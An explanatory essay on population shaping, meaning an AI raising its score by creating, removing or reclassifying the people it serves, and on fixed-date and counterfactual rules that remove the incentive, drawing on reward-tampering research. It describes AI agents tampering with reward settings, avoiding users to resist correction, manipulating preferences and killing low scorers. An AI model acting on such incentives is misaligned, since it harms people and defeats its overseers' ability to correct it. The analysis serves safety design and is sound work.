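# Defining whom an AI serves by a fixed date or by a world without the AI

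## How an AI could change the population it serves

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a single system act on behalf of a large group of people, perhaps everyone alive. The system's objective, the quantity it tries to maximize, must include a rule about whose welfare or preferences count. The people who count are the served population. If the AI's actions can alter that population, it can score higher by making the people in it better off or by changing who belongs to it. Population shaping is creating, preventing, removing or reclassifying people to raise the score.

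Two safeguards are meant to make it useless for the AI to shape the population it serves. One defines that population as it was on a fixed date, and the other as it would be if the AI had had no influence. Both adapt ideas from research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward instead of doing the intended task.

### Scores for many people

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticises the simplest arrangement, in which humanity builds one powerful AI. The AI infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate a social welfare function (a formula that turns everyone's situation into one number for society) and optimises its best estimate. Any plan of this kind needs a list of people, a score for each person and a way to combine the scores.

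The obvious ways to combine people's scores are to add them or average them. If every available action leaves the same people on the list, both methods rank the actions in the same order, because each average is the total divided by the same number. The designers' choice of method matters once actions can change the number of people. Adding someone raises the total if their score is above zero, but raises the average only if their score is above the average of the people already there. Removing someone raises the total only if their score was negative, but raises the average whenever their score was below average.

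*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) connects this to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Adding up everyone's welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that any population of very happy people ranks below some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Averaging welfare avoids that result, but it ranks a world higher if its less happy members simply don't exist. A third formula is unlikely to solve the problem, since the philosopher Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations entails at least one of six similarly troubling conclusions. Both safeguards, the fixed date and the world without the AI, therefore change who is counted and keep the formula the same.

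### What a live rule rewards

A live rule counts whoever exists at the moment of scoring, and the AI's actions help determine who that is. The rule's advantages are that a newborn counts from birth, nobody has to keep a register of names, and the AI does not go on working for people who died a century ago.

A small community is enough to show the effect. It has ten residents, each of whom scores 5 on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, and two children are on the way. The AI that serves the community can choose between two plans:

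- **HELP**: the AI improves the residents' lives, which raises each of them to 7. The two children arrive as expected and score 6.
- **ADD**: the AI leaves the residents at 5, the two children never arrive, and the AI creates 90 new people who are so easily pleased that each scores 10.

HELP leads to twelve people with a total of 82 and an average of 6.83. ADD leads to a hundred people with a total of 950 and an average of 9.5. ADD ranks higher by either total or average, although no resident gains from it.

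The AI also needs far fewer than ninety newcomers. Four who score 10 are enough to give a higher total than HELP, 90 against 82, and six are enough to give a higher average, 6.88 against 6.83. If the objective adds scores, the newcomers don't have to be content. Adding 33 people who score 1 would bring the total to 83, although the average would fall below 2.

If ADD let the missing children be born and they each scored 6, the average would fall from 9.5 to 9.43, but the total would rise from 950 to 962. An averaging AI therefore gains by preventing the births, while an adding AI loses 12 points and would prevent them only if the children used up resources that could support more people at 10.

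An AI scored on the average also gains by removing low scorers. Suppose that five residents score 7 and the other five score 3. If the low scorers leave or die, the average rises from 5 to 7, the same improvement that HELP brings the residents, though no one is happier. Reclassification has the same effect without any violence if whatever process decides who is a resident stops listing those five.

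Creating 90 contented human beings would take a lot of time and resources, but creating software minds might take much less. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that such minds could derive far more benefit than humans from each unit of resources, and that their large numbers are only one of several ways this could happen. The worry also came up on a web forum. In *Brief Question about FAI approaches* ("FAI" is short for friendly AI), Dolores proposed a system that maximises people's average satisfaction. A reply objected that the proposal left open what happens when the population changes, and that present people would have reason to copy themselves if newcomers got an equal say. Dolores conceded that, if new people were simply added in, the fastest route to a high score would be to kill all humans and build "happy monsters" that need few resources. The suggested fix was to require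 that an action also be best for the minds alive now.

### Milder cases in software and politics

Recommender systems, which choose what a platform's users see, already have something like a live rule, since their designers usually score them on whoever is using the service. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They simulated a news service in which each recommendation changes both a reader's interests and how inclined the reader is to come back. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

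Competition between recommenders raised accuracy sooner and changed the user base faster. In typical runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment isn't evidence of how many readers real services lose. It does show that a new training method can speed up the drift even when the measure of success stays the same. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a more capable learner is more likely to find the shortcut.

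A learner may not find an incentive that exists. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, for instance because the learner looks only one step ahead. A live rule makes the incentive to shape the population present, and how an AI is trained partly determines whether that incentive stays hidden.

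A population can also change without any search for a shortcut. An example in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) starts with two groups of 1,000 users and a classifier that serves both well. Random fluctuations then leave one group slightly smaller. Retraining on the remaining users improves the fit for the larger group and worsens it for the smaller, so more of the smaller group leave, and after 500 rounds almost none remain. By then, the average over current users leaves out nearly everyone the system failed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a related loop in which groups whose tastes the model predicts less accurately get less relevant recommendations and engage less.

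Elected politicians face a human version of the live rule, because people who have left a city do not vote in it. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) studies James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston. His expected vote rose with the share of poor Irish in the population, and he used wasteful redistribution and inflammatory rhetoric to encourage richer citizens to leave. Boston stagnated, but Curley kept winning elections. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, such policies can leave even the favoured group worse off, and a longer time horizon makes them more attractive to the politician, contrary to the common view that far-sighted leaders avoid harming their electorate. The same reasoning applies to an AI, because a system that plans over decades takes into account the benefit of a changed population, which a system that looks one step ahead misses.

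### A problem of standing

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, offers a map of the ways in which someone could rig an AI that follows the values of society as a whole. Social choice is the derivation of a group decision from individual views, as in an election, and Baum divides its manipulation according to what any such process has to settle:

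- **Standing**: who counts as a member of society.
- **Measurement**: how the process finds out what each member values.
- **Aggregation**: how it combines those values into one.

Manipulation can happen while people design the system or after it starts running. A designer can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander. Once the system is running, a manipulator can kill rivals, which alters standing, or forcibly assimilate them, which alters measurement. Baum treats all interference with aggregation as a matter of design.

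Baum treats population shaping as a matter of standing. His examples include killing, forced sterilisation, fertility policies meant to preserve a majority and, if AIs themselves have standing, the mass production of AI minds, which might only require copying software onto new hardware. He also observes that if all living adults have standing, a killing does not make the specification of standing any worse, because the dead no longer have standing. This counts against live rules, since the objection to the killing has to come from the law or from an ethical theory outside the social choice process.

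Changing what people want is a measurement problem, because the AI still serves the same people but their satisfaction scores change. An AI that must serve ten particular residents might still try to make those ten easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines this incentive to shift users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Which preference changes are legitimate is still debated, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes, and a rule about whom the AI serves cannot settle that question.

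Baum mostly considers manipulation by humans. In his leading example, someone kills the supporters of every rival ethical view, so that an AI built to follow everyone currently alive adopts the remaining view. In another, a country that has lost the race to build such an AI wipes out the winning country's population. He writes that AI systems "may even incentivize" this kind of behaviour, but he is referring to incentives for people. In population shaping, the AI itself has an incentive to change the population because doing so can raise its score, even if it has no view about which values should prevail. This weakens some of Baum's remedies, such as law enforcement and diplomacy, because they act on people and states and don't change the AI's objective.

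Designers also cannot leave the AI to work out for itself who counts. Baum (2020) argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that who has standing must be decided before the process begins, because any vote on who gets a vote already has an electorate. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### The two safeguards and their scores

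A fixed-date rule counts only the people alive at one reference date. Hibbard (2014) adopted this rule in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* so that his AI would have no motive to create humans who are easier to satisfy. A counterfactual rule counts the people who would exist without the AI's influence. Its baseline is the imagined course of events without that influence.

Let the reference date be the day on which the AI chooses between HELP and ADD.

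| Rule | Who counts | HELP: average (total) | ADD: average (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Whoever exists at scoring | 6.83 (82) | 9.5 (950) |
| Fixed-date | The ten residents | 7 (70) | 5 (50) |
| Counterfactual | The ten residents and the two children | 6.83 (82) | 4.17 (50) |

HELP now wins under both safeguards, because the 90 newcomers add nothing to the score. Adding and averaging also agree again, because neither plan can change the number of people on the list. The safeguards differ over the two children, who do not exist yet on the reference date. The fixed-date rule therefore ignores them, but the counterfactual rule counts them because they would be born in a world without the AI. It counts them even under ADD, where they are never born.

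The figure of 4.17 depends on the assumption that an unborn child scores 0, which a later section examines. In this example, the assumption affects only the margin, because the average for ADD would be at most 5.83 even if each unborn child scored the maximum of 10.

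## What reward-tampering research proposed and what carries over

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI that could tamper with its reward to a bear trained with fish. A bear that can take the fish from the trainer's hand has no need to perform. An AI may have no chance to tamper during training, but it could later work out where its past rewards came from and behave very differently once it can reach the source. The paper cites evidence that leading AI systems can already carry out weak forms of reward tampering in artificial test scenarios.

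In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first circulated in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed several proposals for removing the motive to tamper, including the two behind the safeguards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. They studied agents capable enough to find the best available plan and left tests on trained systems to later work.

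### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues use a small simulated world, laid out as a grid of squares, as their running example. The agent moves from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. At each time step the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

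where d and r are settings that can each be +1 or −1. The intended settings are d = +1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with settings that reward rocks instead of diamonds. A human user stands on one square and corrects both settings if the agent visits. Each setting also has a square of its own, and the agent can flip the setting by stepping there. The designers are counting on the agent not to walk around the user and not to step on the settings, but nothing in the reward enforces either condition.

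An ordinary agent maximises the reward it will receive under whatever settings are in force at the time. Its best plan is to make both settings +1 and collect everything. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then give it a reward of 2 per time step, although under the intended settings they would cancel out.

Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. They distinguish it from feeding the reward function false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. Population shaping resembles reward function tampering because the list of people served is part of the function that scores the state of the world. A rule about whom to count does not stop an AI from faking reports of how those people are doing.

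### How a diagram reveals an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the events they affect and the rewards that follow. An arrow from one item to another means the first may affect the second. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to influence illness because they have no control over who falls ill.

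Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition. Suppose that an agent acts optimally, but one variable X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d. Everything else follows from the agent's real decision and from this altered X. If the change in X makes a difference to expected utility, and does so for every optimal way of acting, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. In symbols, the condition is

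E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's utility, X(d) is the value of X under decision d, and both expectations take into account what the agent has observed. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Researchers still use this test, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied it to a method for training language models.

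In the gridworld, two chains lead from the agent's action to its reward:

- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → settings → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward only through the first chain, so they need to cut the second.

An agent can have an incentive to control X only if the diagram contains a chain through X, but such a chain does not guarantee the incentive. *Agent Incentives* notes that the method does not measure how strong an incentive is and that its users must already know what causes what. The method also covers only influence that is useful to the agent, so an agent with no incentive to control X can still change X as a side effect.

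### Keeping the current reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge all future events by its current reward function. Let S(t) be the state of the world at time t and θ(t) the reward function's settings at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S(t); θ(t)) over future times. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's principle, current-reward-function optimisation, acts at time k to maximise the sum of R(S(t); θ(k)). The settings θ(k) are already in place when the agent acts, so it cannot influence them.

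At the next step the agent consults the settings again, and they may have changed. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then push the rocks out to make room for diamonds. The agent's behaviour depends on whether it plans for this time inconsistency.

An agent that *considers* time inconsistency predicts that new settings would lead it to act later in ways that its current settings count as mistakes. The diagram therefore contains a new chain, from the present action through the later settings and the later action to the outcomes that the current settings reward. The agent's only incentive regarding the settings is to preserve them. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the settings squares. It no longer rewrites its objective to get easy reward, but it resists legitimate correction.

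An agent that *ignores* time inconsistency plans as if its current settings would govern everything it does later. It therefore has no incentive to change the settings or protect them. Because it doesn't avoid the user, the user corrects the settings and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

For Everitt and colleagues, which version is better depends on the case. An agent that considers time inconsistency protects its reward function from accidents, whereas one that ignores it leaves people free to change the function. They also cite work suggesting that the learning algorithm can determine which kind of agent emerges. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally produce agents that consider time inconsistency. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action that looks best, may naturally produce agents that ignore it.

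*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the principle into a working method for agents that learn by trial and error. When a reward differs from what the agent's learned model predicted, the agent simulates training with and without that experience before deciding whether to learn from it. It scores the resulting behaviours by its current estimate of value, and keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

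One test used a rocks-and-diamonds world in which the agent gets +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, until it finds a switch that makes rocks appear to be worth +10. Ordinary learners exploited the switch. The new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, in this test and in six other tasks.

The method depends on what the agent learned before it had a chance to tamper. In one of the other gridworlds, an agent with no earlier, tamper-free experience behaved like an ordinary learner. The check can also allow a shortcut that the current estimate already values. In a simpler variant, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the early training and dropped the check. The frozen model was good enough in five of the seven tasks, but performance collapsed where the model contained errors. None of these experiments involved a population, but designers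 who use a fixed-date rule similarly need an accurate list of people from before the AI could influence it.

### Using the reward function that would have existed

The other approach gives the agent a reward function that its actions can never change. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain it with an envelope that contains the agent's instructions. If the agent must follow what someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect its goal. It can write its own instructions if it must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour. They then consider an agent that must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. This agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. These three instructions work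 like a fixed-date rule, a live rule and a counterfactual rule.

To make this precise, the designers choose a *safe policy*, a fixed way of behaving that should have little influence on the reward function. The agent asks what the reward function would have been if it had followed the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues describe how such an agent evaluates a plan:

1. It predicts how the world and the settings would develop under the plan.
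2. From this prediction and its past observations, it infers what the settings would have been under the safe policy.
3. It uses those counterfactual settings to score what the plan would really bring about.

The second step uses a twin network, which the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one. The modeller starts with a causal model, in which each event depends on other events and on background factors that the model doesn't explain, such as luck. The modeller then copies every event and connects the originals and the copies to the same background factors. The originals represent what happens. Among the copies, the safe policy replaces the agent's own choices, so they represent what would have happened under that policy. Because the background factors are shared,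 observations of the real world also give information about the imagined one.

In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the settings can predict that this visit would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The result depends heavily on the choice of safe policy. If the designers had made standing still the safe policy, the user would never have corrected the settings in the imagined world, and the agent would gather rocks.

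Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in another gridworld, where an agent asks its mother or father whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks, the agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoids asking and goes to the banker's square. It expects a reward of 4.9, but by the parents' standard it gets −0.1. The counterfactual agent already knows what its mother would have said and goes straight to the doctor's square, for a reward of 0.9. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent gains nothing by avoiding an unwelcome answer. It does not test the choice of default policy, because the default was to ask the mother and the researchers counted her answer as correct.

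According to Everitt and colleagues, a counterfactual agent's only remaining incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. They warn that seeking information can be harmful too, for example if an agent forcefully interrogates its user. The agent may also disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

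The approach also takes more computation, though how much more depends on the model. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) shows that the treewidth of a twin network is at most twice that of the original network, plus one. Treewidth measures how densely connected a graph is, and it governs how much computation many exact calculations need. This result applies to a fully specified causal model, and getting one may be harder than doing the calculations. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) objects that twin networks rely on a strong assumption that the background factors are independent of one another. No test can confirm this assumption, because it concerns how the real world relates to the imagined one, and nobody ever observes both.

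### From reward functions to populations

Everitt and colleagues generalize from these designs to any sensitive variable that an agent could gain by influencing. Designers can keep the agent's influence over that variable from affecting its reward, either by judging the future with the variable's current value or by using a variable the agent cannot influence. The first approach leads to time inconsistency, while the second is harder to specify and takes more computation. The researchers expected both to be useful well beyond reward tampering.

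*Agent Incentives* applies the lesson to a recommender system that could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. It proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, as long as the model represents the original user.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives another example, which is close to reclassifying people. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and it later sells drinks at the bar. It earns reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everyone. The paper's counterfactual remedy ties the reward to whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked identity documents. The robot then gives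 wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot loses reward each time it asks for documents, so checking everyone would be a poor policy, but it works well as a reference point.

For a served population, the sensitive variable is the list of people who count.

| Reward tampering | Served population |
|---|---|
| Implemented reward function | People whose welfare or preferences the objective counts |
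| Tampering with the settings | Population shaping |
| Current value of the reward function | People alive at the reference date |
| Safe policy | Baseline |
| Reward function under the safe policy | People who would exist without the AI's influence |

The table overstates how closely the reference date matches the current value. Schmidhuber's principle uses the latest reward function at every step, so its closest counterpart is a re-set rule that keeps moving the reference date forward. A date that never moves avoids time inconsistency because the AI serves the same people throughout, but it also prevents later births or corrections from changing the list. Whether the AI considers or ignores time inconsistency matters only if the designers let the date move.

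The safe policy can also differ from the baseline. In the gridworld, the agent is present in the imagined world, and its visit to the user produces the right reward function. "Without the AI's influence" might instead mean a world where nobody built the AI, or one where it exists but does nothing. Each of these could produce a different list of people.

### People also affect the world

The gridworld settings affect only the agent's reward and, through it, what the agent does, and the analysis depends on this. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it does not directly affect the rest of the world. They also assume that rewards are *state-based*, meaning that a given reward function's evaluation of a future moment depends on the state of the world at that moment and not on which reward function is then in force. Finally, they assume that the reward function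 carries no information about how the world will develop. The analysis requires this last assumption for the agent that considers time inconsistency and for the counterfactual agent, but not for the agent that ignores time inconsistency.

Populations do not fit these assumptions well. People work, vote, compete for housing and have children, so a change in who exists changes much more than the list. Privacy can fail even if only the list changes. An AI that adds a neighbouring town to the people it serves may win that town's cooperation, and Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case in which an agent changes its reward function to show others that it will cooperate. Rewards may also fail to be state-based. If residents are unhappy that the AI will not serve their grandchildren, the score for today's residents depends on who is on a later list. We can also infer a lot about what will happen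 next from who is alive now.

For example, suppose that in the previous section's community of ten residents, the 90 newcomers under ADD work for the residents and raise each of them from 5 to 9. The fixed-date rule now gives ADD an average of 9, against 7 for HELP. The counterfactual rule gives ADD 7.5, against 6.83 for HELP, if we again assign 0 to the two children who are never born. ADD scores higher under both rules, even though neither rule counts any of the 90 people it creates.

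In a diagram, an AI under a live rule has two chains that lead through the people who exist:

- action → who exists → who counts → score
- action → who exists → what those people do → welfare of the people who count → score

Both safeguards break the first chain and leave the second in place. A newcomer's own happiness adds nothing to the score, so the AI has no reason to create people just because they are easy to please. Removing an unhappy person does not take them off the list. In the earlier example of five residents at 7 and five at 3, the deaths of the low scorers would now lower the average from 5 to 3.5 if the objective scores a dead person at 0.

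The remaining reasons all depend on how some people affect others. Governments already act on some of them, for example when they encourage doctors to move to a town that has none. Others are more troubling, because an AI could gain by preventing the births of people who would compete with those it serves. The diagram cannot show which of these reasons would be strong. To find out, designers would need to estimate how much each additional person helps or harms the people on the list.

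## The case for serving the people alive at a reference date

A fixed-date rule stops the AI from influencing who counts, because nothing the AI does after the reference date can change who was alive on that date.

The rule is also less demanding for its designers. A counterfactual rule needs a model of a world that never happens, and nobody can check such a model against events. A fixed-date rule depends only on whether someone was alive on a particular day, which records or relatives can usually establish. For a small community, the designers can list the names. No complete register of humanity exists, so for a global system they might have to write a description, such as "everyone alive at noon on 1 January", and leave the AI to find out who fits it. A description is also harder to corrupt than a register, because an AI can change a register by deleting names but cannot change who was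 alive by destroying evidence.

### A written list and frozen values

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), worked out how such a list could fit into an AI's objective, and his 2014 book develops the same design. A first system learns but does not act in the world. It watches many separate AI assistants of about human ability talk with people, and it builds a model of the world that includes what each person values. A second system then uses this model to choose actions. The designers compile the list, called D, when they create the second system, so the reference date comes before that system has acted.

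The second system scores a possible future by polling simulated people. It predicts a future F and asks its model of each person in D to rate F from 0 to 1. For young children, the models of their parents or guardians answer. Let v(d, t, F) be the rating that person d gives to F when judging by the values d holds at time t. In this simplified notation, Hibbard's first formula is an average:

score of F = [sum of v(d, end of F, F) over everyone in D] ÷ |D|

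where |D| is the number of people on the list. Each person judges the future as the person they would be by then. Hibbard rejects this version because the AI could raise the ratings by altering people. A drawing in the 2014 book shows an AI that performs brain surgery on a person so that it will be rewarded whether or not it helps. The remedy is to have people judge by their earlier values:

score of F = [sum of v(d, reference date, F) over everyone in D] ÷ |D|

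In the second formula, a model of each person as they were on the reference date explores a simulation of F and then rates it. Suppose an AI could leave a woman in poverty but alter her brain so that she gives her life the top rating. She contributes a 1 under the first formula, but under the second, the model of her unaltered self might rate that future 0.1.

In 2014, Hibbard wrote the score as a function of three things: the history from which the AI learned its model of the world, the moment at which people's values are taken, and the future being scored. Separating the first two makes it possible to update the AI's knowledge without changing the values, although Hibbard at first used the same moment for both.

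Even with frozen values, if D meant whoever is alive at the end of F, the AI could fill the future with people who give high ratings from the start. To prevent this, Hibbard fixes D at the reference date too. He gave this explanation in 2012 and repeated it almost verbatim in 2014. His final formula also passes each rating through a function f that rises steeply at low ratings and more gently at high ones, so the AI gains more by helping people who are badly off.

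Hibbard offers no proof that the design avoids every unintended behaviour, and he acknowledges that the simulated people only picture a future rather than live through it. The sums are too large for any computer to calculate exactly. But these difficulties come from how he measures values, not from the list. A cruder objective that averages people's survey answers could use the same D. Hibbard wants the AI to renew both the values and the list periodically, which a later section discusses.

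### Why the list starts with everyone alive

Hibbard's reason for fixing D explains why the list should not grow, but not who should be on it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has answered that question for his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Under it, a very advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

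*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from the billions of people then alive and leaves it to their improved wishes whether to admit anyone else, such as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky wanted a starting point that people could correct later, because he did not trust programmers to get such questions right the first time. A narrow starting group suits this aim because its members can later admit a group that was wrongly left out, whereas a group that was wrongly included would have a say in every later decision, including any about its own membership.

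Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky and others edited, adds a political argument. It calls the living a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Unlike the dead, living people can protest or withdraw their support if a project ignores them. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot protest either, but the article includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and exceptions would complicate the boundary.

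A commenter on the article disputes that the living are the obvious group to choose. A traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived, a rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would accept the list without argument. It is a weaker objection to the argument from correction, which only requires that the people on the list be able to extend it. A separate problem is that Arbital's reason for including infants also applies to people born after the reference date, who will live in the same future.

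If an AI serves only a list of living people, how well it protects anyone else depends on whether it counts the listed people's welfare or their preferences. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 years with it, if the launch goes well. Launching at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which is more than 40.

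An AI built to maximise the remaining years of life of the people on its list would accept that gamble. In Hibbard's design, people rate whole futures, and Hibbard argues that every sane person would give human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating. People outside the list would then have some protection, but only to the extent that people on the list care about them.

### What a dead member contributes

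People on the list will die, so the designers must decide how to score them afterwards. Suppose ten residents are rated on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. Eight score 6 and two score 1, so the average is 5. Then the two unhappy residents die and nothing else changes.

| How the objective treats the two dead residents | New average |
|---|---|
| It drops them | 48 ÷ 8 = 6 |
| It keeps them at their last score | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 |
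| It keeps them at 0 | 48 ÷ 10 = 4.8 |

If the dead are dropped from the count, the AI gains by killing the people it has served worst, just as it does under a rule that counts whoever is currently alive. Keeping each dead person's last score removes that gain but gives the AI no reason to keep them alive. It also rewards well-timed deaths, because a resident who dies on the happiest day of her life contributes that day's score forever. Of the three options, only scoring the dead as zero makes the AI lose when they die.

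In his 2014 book, Hibbard keeps dead members on the list and scores them 0, because he fears that an AI would otherwise cause the deaths of people who give low ratings. He also considers removing people only after they have died, just before the AI calculates its next action. The AI would then have no motive to kill, because each calculation would still count a planned death as 0. He rejects this option because the AI's design would keep changing the list in ways that conflict with the actions that maximise its score.

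Scoring death as zero removes the AI's incentive to kill because zero is the lowest rating on Hibbard's scale. If scores could be negative, the death of someone at −2 would raise the total by 2, and the AI would again have a reason to kill. But an AI that gives death the lowest possible score would never treat it as better than continued suffering. It might keep a dying patient alive against her wishes to preserve a score of 1.

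Hibbard's formulas, as written, handle such a patient better than that. They assign zero to a person who is dead at the moment whose values are used to judge futures. If that moment is the reference date, everyone on a new list is alive then and can rate futures that include their own death. The formulas therefore count the rating of a patient who would rather die than endure a long illness.

Even when the dead count as zero, killing people can raise the average if it helps the survivors enough. The two deaths in the example lower the total by 2 points, so the average rises if each of the eight survivors gains more than 0.25, perhaps from the housing that becomes free. Hibbard's function f makes the required gain much larger. If f is the square root, for example, each survivor would have to rise from 6 to about 7.3 before the average increased.

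A designer might go further and have the AI maximise the lowest score on the list, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Hibbard found that deaths make this unworkable. If dead members count as 0, the first death permanently fixes the lowest score at 0. If they are dropped from the list, killing the two unhappy residents raises the lowest score from 1 to 6. This is one of his reasons for preferring the average with f.

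### Which date to choose

An AI cannot change who was alive at a date before its creation, but people who know of a future reference date can change who is alive when it arrives. In Baum's example, a country wipes out the winner of an AI race, and because the winner's AI follows everyone currently alive, it adopts the killers' values. Baum thinks that states would rarely go so far to influence an ordinary system, but that a superintelligent one might tempt them. He especially worries that an attacker could miscalculate, for instance by starting a nuclear war whose effects on the climate ruin every country. If the designers announced a future reference date, such an attacker would have a reason to strike before it.

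In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story on the forum LessWrong, an AI that follows Yudkowsky's proposal will start work in a week and give every human equal weight. The villain uploads his mind to a computer and makes a trillion copies, each with a slightly different experience so that it might count as a separate person. If they all count, the rest of humanity would have less than 1% of the weight.

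In the discussion below the story, the reader Alexandros first suggested counting all the humans who could exist. The story's author replied that this would require a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds, and that whoever wrote the definition could steer the result. Listing existing people only requires telling humans apart from other existing things. Alexandros then suggested using the past date when someone first introduced the idea of such an AI.

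Using a past reference date stops the villain, because his copies did not exist then and so do not count. Whether it also stops Baum's attackers depends on how the AI scores the dead. Suppose the country that built the AI has 60 people and its attacker has 40. Everyone gives 8 points to a future that follows their own country's values and 2 to one that follows the other's. The builders' future wins by 560 points to 440. The attackers then kill all 60 builders after the reference date. If the AI scores the dead as 0, the builders' future falls to 80 points and the attackers' falls to 320, so the AI now favors the attackers' future.

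The 60 are still on the list, but their score is now the same whatever the AI does, so it no longer affects any decision. Hibbard makes the same point about living people who rate every future equally. If the AI instead keeps using the ratings the 60 would have given on the reference date, and those ratings depend only on whose values prevail, the totals stay at 560 and 440 and the attack achieves nothing. Scoring the dead at zero is enough to deter the AI from killing for a better average, but to deter a rival country, the designers would have to let the dead keep their influence, including people who died peacefully decades earlier.

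Another reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* asked how far back the date should go. A list from 2000 favours groups that grew quickly during the twentieth century, while a list from 1900 favours groups that grew before then. Baum raises a more serious version of this problem. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them, and he argues that an AI that ignores this accepts that "might makes right". Nobody knows exactly how large that share would be, partly because imported diseases also killed many people. An earlier date cannot repair the injustice, because a list from before the conquest of the Americas would include only people who are now dead.

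One commenter on the story proposed a narrower test, disregarding only population changes made to gain influence over the AI. The commenter compared this to inheritance, where an heir who kills another heir after the owner's death usually forfeits a share. Courts can investigate motives case by case, but an AI that serves billions of people needs a simpler rule. Choosing a date before anyone had the motive achieves much the same result without an inquiry. The date need not be any earlier, and each additional year leaves out more people who are now alive.

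Even Alexandros's suggestion would leave out everyone who is now under 22, because the list would date from May 2004, the month of Yudkowsky's essay. Designers could leave out far fewer people by choosing a date shortly before they announce the rule, but someone might guess what was coming and act early.

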